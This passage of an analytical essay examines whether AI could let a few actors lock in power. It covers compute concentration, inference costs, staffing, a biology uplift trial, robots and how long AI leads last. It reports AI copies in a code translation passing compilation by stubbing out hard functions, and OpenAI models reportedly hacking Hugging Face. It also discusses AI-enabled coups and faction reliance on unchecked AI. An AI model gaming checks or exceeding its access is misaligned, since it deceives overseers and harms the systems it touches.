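*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, using public data. Each system stood on a single campus, used AI chips, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. In H100-equivalents, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000.

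Companies owned less than 40% of this computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The largest known system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed as much electricity as 250,000 American households. The largest public system, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

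The survey covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers by performance. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It probably covers governments better than companies, because governments publish more. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues still consider the shares of countries and sectors reliable. They are less sure about the trend for China, whose share seemed to reach 40% in early 2022 before it fell, possibly because of gaps in the data.

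Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, their cost 1.9-fold and their power needs twofold. If those rates continued after March 2025, the largest system in October 2026 would cost nearly $20 billion and need around 900 megawatts. By 2030 it would need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap between them widened by about 40% each year.

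A government that owns few chips can still rent them, and it may be able to take over the ones on its territory. If so, the American and Chinese governments could together control about 90% of the computing power in the survey. Other governments, most companies and all small groups would depend on renting. A renter can get a lot of work done in a few weeks, but the chips' owner can cut off access, just as a developer can cut off customers who pay to use its model.

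All the world's chips together would not have been enough for capable AI to watch everyone in 2025. The world had roughly six to eleven million H100-equivalents in March of that year, if the survey covers 10–20% of the total. If watching one person took one H100 full time, that would have been enough to watch about one person in a thousand.

This could change within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the same chips can also do more each year as methods improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate of this gain for open models at a fixed level of performance: 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. At these combined rates, the number of copies that could be run would grow about eightfold a year, and a thousandfold in a little over three years. An actor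 who bought no more chips would get only the 3.2-fold gain, so his copies would make up a shrinking share of the world's total even as their number grew.

### The price of running a model

The number of model copies an actor can afford to run on rented compute depends on the price of inference. Suppliers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A task can be expensive even when the price per token is low, because models that reason at length use far more tokens.

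In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what each model cost to run on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. The price fell much faster for hard tasks than for easy ones. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

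Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its model o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. The cost of running a model good enough for lock-in should fall quickly once one exists if lock-in takes a fixed level of capability, but it may keep rising if lock-in takes a better model than anyone else's.

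*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in the price per token. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a measure of each model's capability, based on thousands of test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. In the first seven months of 2026, the price for a given capability did not fall.

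The price per completed task is even less certain. Zhu's estimates are compatible with either a fall or a rise, mainly because the data include only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026. Zhu had to assume that token use was the same in earlier months, and withdrew a result about price per task that appeared in the paper's first version. Zhu also reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't test this estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value in Emberson and Roodman's data.

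The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the estimates of faster decline track the cheapest way of reaching a given standard. Someone trying to lock in values on a small budget would look for the cheapest adequate model, so the estimates of faster decline are probably a better guide to what they would pay. However, those estimates are based on tests with known answers. No comparable record exists for work that takes months and has no answer key, such as running a ministry or an intelligence service.

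### How few people could direct the work

An AI-enabled coup depends on AI replacing many of the people rulers now need. The best evidence on whether it can comes from programming, where AI has replaced more human work than in most other fields.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs that gets over 22 million downloads a month. Memory errors kept crashing it, so he wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many such errors. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, using about $165,000 of computation at list prices.

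Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the model to follow in translating the program, and tried them on three files. He then had up to 64 copies of the model working at once. Every copy that wrote code had at least two others checking its work, with instructions to look for reasons the code would fail. At first the copies undid one another's work. Later, some of them got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner corrected these problems by changing the copies' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He used an existing set of tests, with more than a million checks, to tell when the new version worked.

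The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner says the team has since fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation that the result is usable when he found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells access to Claude. He also knew the program extremely well and had a finished version to copy and a reliable way to check the copy, conditions that hold for few of the tasks involved in gaining or keeping political power.

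His figures also give a rough price for a large AI workforce. If all 64 copies worked throughout the 11 days, each cost about $235 a day, or $86,000 a year. A million copies would cost about $86 billion a year, which only the richest states and companies could afford. If the price of the same performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, the cost would drop below $1 billion in two to three years. Many more actors could then pay for a workforce of that size, if they could find enough chips and models of that quality were good enough.

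Studies of large numbers of programmers show much smaller gains in finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

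Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains after AI has written the code, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that *x* is the amount of AI output, *h* is the amount of human effort, and both have equal weight. Finished output *y* is then

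*y* = (½*x*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3))^(−1/3).

If AI-written code (*x*) and human work (*h*) both start at 1, so does finished output (*y*). If *x* then grows without limit while *h* stays the same, *y* rises by only about 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how a small amount of necessary human work can limit output, however much code AI writes.

Earlier tools had even smaller effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to their published data (2026), this increased programmers' output by 3.6%.

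Studies like these have limits. Programmers who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't, although Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this. They could not measure software quality directly or count programs that companies use only internally. People may simply need time to discover new apps. The data end in early 2026, and the limiting human steps may disappear as AI gets better at checking its own work.

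Sumner avoided much of the delay by having AI do the reviewing as well. A small faction could likewise have some AI systems plan and act while others checked them. It would then need very few people, but, like the plotters of an AI-enabled coup, it would have to trust the systems. If it didn't trust them, it would need loyal people to check their work, and using more systems would mean more checking. How far AI removes the need for staff therefore depends on alignment as well as capability. This is less of a problem for states and large firms, which already employ many people who could do the checking.

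### Laboratory skills

An AI system can explain a laboratory procedure to a user who still can't carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the size of this gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

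Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and generally got further through the other procedures before failing. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

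Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

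The trial does not rule out a fairly large benefit from AI. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nearly all the models were also old, released before August 2025, and participants could use them only during the sessions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much more capable models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

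In other ways the trial was easier than acting alone would be. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the steps, and did not require anyone to carry out the whole process. A novice acting alone would have to buy equipment and materials without attracting attention. Missing laboratory skills are mainly an obstacle for individuals, because a state or a company can hire trained biologists and a well-funded group may be able to recruit a few.

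The trial also concerns a skill more useful for destroying civilisation than for ruling it. It is still relevant to lock-in because it shows how much practical work can remain after information becomes almost free, and an actor who wanted to dominate the world would need far more than one laboratory.

### Whether cheaper robots would remove the barrier

Cheap, capable robots would remove the skill barrier. Once one robot can do delicate laboratory work, anyone with the same kind of robot can copy its software. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A person who could buy such tools would no longer need steady hands or years of practice, but would still need materials that suppliers could refuse to sell.

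Robots would do less to give small actors the means of conquest. Building them takes metal, energy, factory space and time, which can't be copied like software. If robots became cheap, states could buy them too. Suppose a group has 100 robots that can build more robots, and a state has a million. If both populations double every year, the group will have more than a million after 14 years, but the state will still have 10,000 times as many. To overtake the state, the group would have to grow its robot population faster for a long time, probably while hiding a large industry.

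Robots that build more robots could make a much greater difference when the threshold is fixed. A group that needed a million robots to launch its own interstellar settlement would have them in those 14 years, however many robots the state had. But settling the whole galaxy would take so much energy that the group would have to build enormous collectors in space without anyone stopping it or claiming the same sunlight. Settling only a few nearby stars would take much less energy, but would also lock in much less of the future. Cheap robotics therefore seems most likely to help small actors destroy things, and least likely to help them keep territory that others want.

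Physical weakness could also prevent a firm from using its lead in AI. A company may own more chips than most governments, but its data centres stand on some state's land and need power from a grid that the state can disconnect. Unless the company controls an army or has a government's support, it could lose everything to a fairly small number of soldiers. It could be less vulnerable if it secretly built its own automated weapons, or if the state's automated weapons already ran on its models.

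The table gives rough judgements about which unmet needs would prevent each kind of actor from achieving global lock-in in late 2026 if a sufficiently capable model existed. "Individuals" excludes rulers and chief executives, who can use the resources of a state or a firm.

| Need | States | Firms | Small groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware to run a few copies | Excludes almost none | Excludes only small firms | Excludes poorly funded groups | Excludes most, unless they rent |
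| Secure control of enough chips for millions of copies | Excludes all but a few, mainly the United States and China | Excludes all but the largest | Excludes all | Excludes all |
| Staff to direct and check the work | Excludes few | Excludes few large firms | Excludes most, unless AI can do the checking reliably | Excludes nearly all, for the same reason |
| Laboratory skills, where needed | Excludes few | Excludes few that can hire specialists | Excludes groups without a specialist | Excludes most |
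| Armed force, factories and territory | Excludes all but the strongest | Excludes all without a state's support | Excludes all, unless they seize a state | Excludes all, unless they seize a state |

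## Whether an early lead in AI lasts

If locking in values requires a large lead, transformative AI reduces the number of actors able to do so only if someone gains that lead before the others catch up. The leading developers are now a few months ahead of their followers, and how large an advantage this gives them depends on how fast AI improves in those months.

### What a few months' lead is worth

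Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, and that a follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. At any given time, the follower then has

2^(−*L*/*d*)

of the leader's capability. Open models were about four months behind in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A four-month lag leaves a follower with half the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, and a sixteenth if it doubles every month.

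Some followers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each of these lags, the table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's:

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
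| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 14 months | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

If both sides grow at the same steady rate, the leader's capability stays the same multiple of the follower's. The multiple rises when the leader speeds up before the follower does. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, with capability doubling every four months, when its AI becomes good enough to make capability double every month. Over the next four months, the leader's capability doubles four times and the follower's once, so the multiple rises from 2 to 16. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up too, so the multiple stays at 16 until the leader reaches a limit. Four months later, the follower catches up. If AI also made copying faster and cut the lag to one month, the multiple would fall back to 2.

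With super-exponential growth, as in Davidson's model of competing economies, the leader's size or capability becomes a larger multiple of the follower's even if the time lag is constant. In one case from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. The follower's capability is then the leader's raised to a fixed power, which depends on the lag. If that power is one half, the follower has 10 when the leader has 100, and 1,000 when the leader has a million. The paper's main subject is the generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. A leader four months ahead is two generations ahead if each takes two months, and about 17 if each takes a week. Very rapid growth would probably end once developers could not shorten the generation time any further.

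None of these multiples measures power. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't make its owner twice as powerful. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. For one calculation, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as *e* raised to the index score. By that definition, the eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was a factor of about 3,000. The paper's result doesn't depend on this definition, but the factor doesn't measure how much stronger the leader is.

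### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead after GPT-4's, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Some of the 17 changes may have been between models from the same developer.

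All the leading models since 2023 have been American, but no firm has kept the lead for long. Whether a lead has lasted therefore depends on whether the actors that matter are firms or states.

The leading firms are also close together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48. Stanford's AI institute reports that in March, Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points on a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. But people comparing chatbot answers may not notice which model is better at AI research.

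The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the top model's advantage over the rest really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. He may be right, but percentages of an index score are poor evidence. The formula behind Epoch's index uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would shrink all the percentages without changing any predictions.

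The frequent changes of lead are also a limited guide to the future, because people did most of the research behind these models. A developer whose AI did the research might be much harder to overtake.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, so most of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

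The remaining human work limits the gain, as it did for the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where checking the code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

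In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's part in each kind of task, from no involvement to full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). By August Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own model did the rating. The figures also measure who does the work rather than how fast it goes.

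Staff surveys are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the sample size and framing of the company's survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI fully automates it.

The best evidence so far is a later METR review of Anthropic, published in November. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic let METR draw its own conclusions but redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't fully check them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says AI is speeding up the company's research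 but that it is hard to say by how much. Part of the doubling may come from more staff and chips. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though it thinks the pace of development could increase further.

A faster pace widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and then works twice as fast as its follower for six months. It makes a year's progress while the follower makes six months', so its lead grows to ten months at the follower's pace. If capability doubles every four months at that pace, the leader's advantage rises from a factor of 2 to 5.7. But nothing suggests that Anthropic is speeding up alone. OpenAI's spending on AI for its median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison reproduces.

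### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a developer's staff and chips stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *s* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, *s* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and *c* is how many points the index rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

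They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. Epoch's data give about 6.5 for *c*. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if *s* is above about 0.15, that is, if each additional point makes research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate *s*, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the gain would have had to be about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

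This conclusion is sensitive to *r*. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

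An acceleration could also start and then stop. If training a model involved two equally expensive processes and AI could improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Research might also run short of data, or of chips for experiments. The leader would then lose its advantage as followers went through the same acceleration, unless it had already used that advantage. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms while improving slowly at tasks that are harder to check. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research without being much better at running a country.

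METR (2026) reports that its two researchers among the paper's nine authors don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the feedback could become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rivals might then notice the leader pulling ahead only when it was too late to catch up.

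Growth in the wider economy could strengthen the feedback by paying for more research and chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their model, growth becomes explosive within six years. A lead that depended on this wider feedback would belong to a country or an alliance more than to a single firm.

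### What outgrowing the world would take

In his post for Forethought, Davidson also argues that a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Super-exponential growth favours larger economies, but countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

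Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

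The leader would also have to survive with much less trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If output doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

Davidson's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Rivals can distil a model they pay to use, and take apart a robot to see how it works. American firms would also want to sell AI to the rest of the world, where most of the factories and workers are. If an American AI showed a German factory how to build better robots, those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban very profitable sales and make its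 own country poorer for a while. Davidson thinks a small group might do this after seizing power in a coup, or a group of allies might do it to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

An alliance would leave several governments in charge, but perhaps not for long. Davidson notes that if 51 of 100 equal actors outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, only two actors would be left after seven rounds. Fear of being left behind in a later round might keep the first 51 from starting. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear, and a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

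Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to acquire more factories and machines than everyone else has before a rival caught up. The world's factories and machines are worth about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion worth and had nine months would have to double its stock every month. He originally estimated that such a stock might double once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion would come first and give the company much better AI to design its machines.

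The order of events also matters for countries. If software improvements ran out within a year while factories still had a decade of rapid growth ahead, lagging countries would soon have equally good AI and could use it for most of that decade.

The Industrial Revolution left some countries behind for a very long time. In 1800 Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's, and today it is about 25 times, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). But Britain did not stay ahead of the United States or Germany, and whether a country can dominate others depends on its lead over its strongest rivals.

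Davidson suggests that the leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space before others caught up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, it would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take everything, in which case the country might claim even more.

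### Pauses and unreleased models

A leader that pauses alone gives its followers time to catch up. If it is four months ahead and pauses for two, its lead shrinks to two months. Its advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.4 if capability doubles every four months, and from 16 to 4 if it doubles every month. A pause of seven weeks, the median time a leading model has stayed on top, could be enough to lose the lead altogether. Anthropic argues that a developer pausing alone would only change who leads, and it wants a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. A joint pause would still narrow the lead if it covered only the largest training runs, because followers could keep enlarging their own runs until they reached the same size.

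Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI still tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but this is weak evidence that pauses do little to set a developer back. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-6 Astra in late July, when spending per researcher began to climb steeply. If he is right, most of the work on that model was done by then, and any setback from the pause would appear in later models. Researchers can also keep looking for better methods during a pause and use them when training resumes.

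Ordinary safety work slows a leader much less. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, so a rival of the same size that did no safety work would have had only about 6% more for other research.

Keeping the best model private could widen a lead, because only the leader's staff could use it for research. Keeping methods secret would help too. McCandlish said METR's report was redacted partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. But a developer that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue that could pay for more chips, so it might sell its second-best model instead.

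Public rankings can't show a lead in unreleased models. If one developer kept its strongest models for internal research, the top place on Epoch's index could keep changing every seven weeks while that developer pulled steadily ahead. Outside evaluators might notice, and Anthropic has promised to give some of them access comparable to its employees'.
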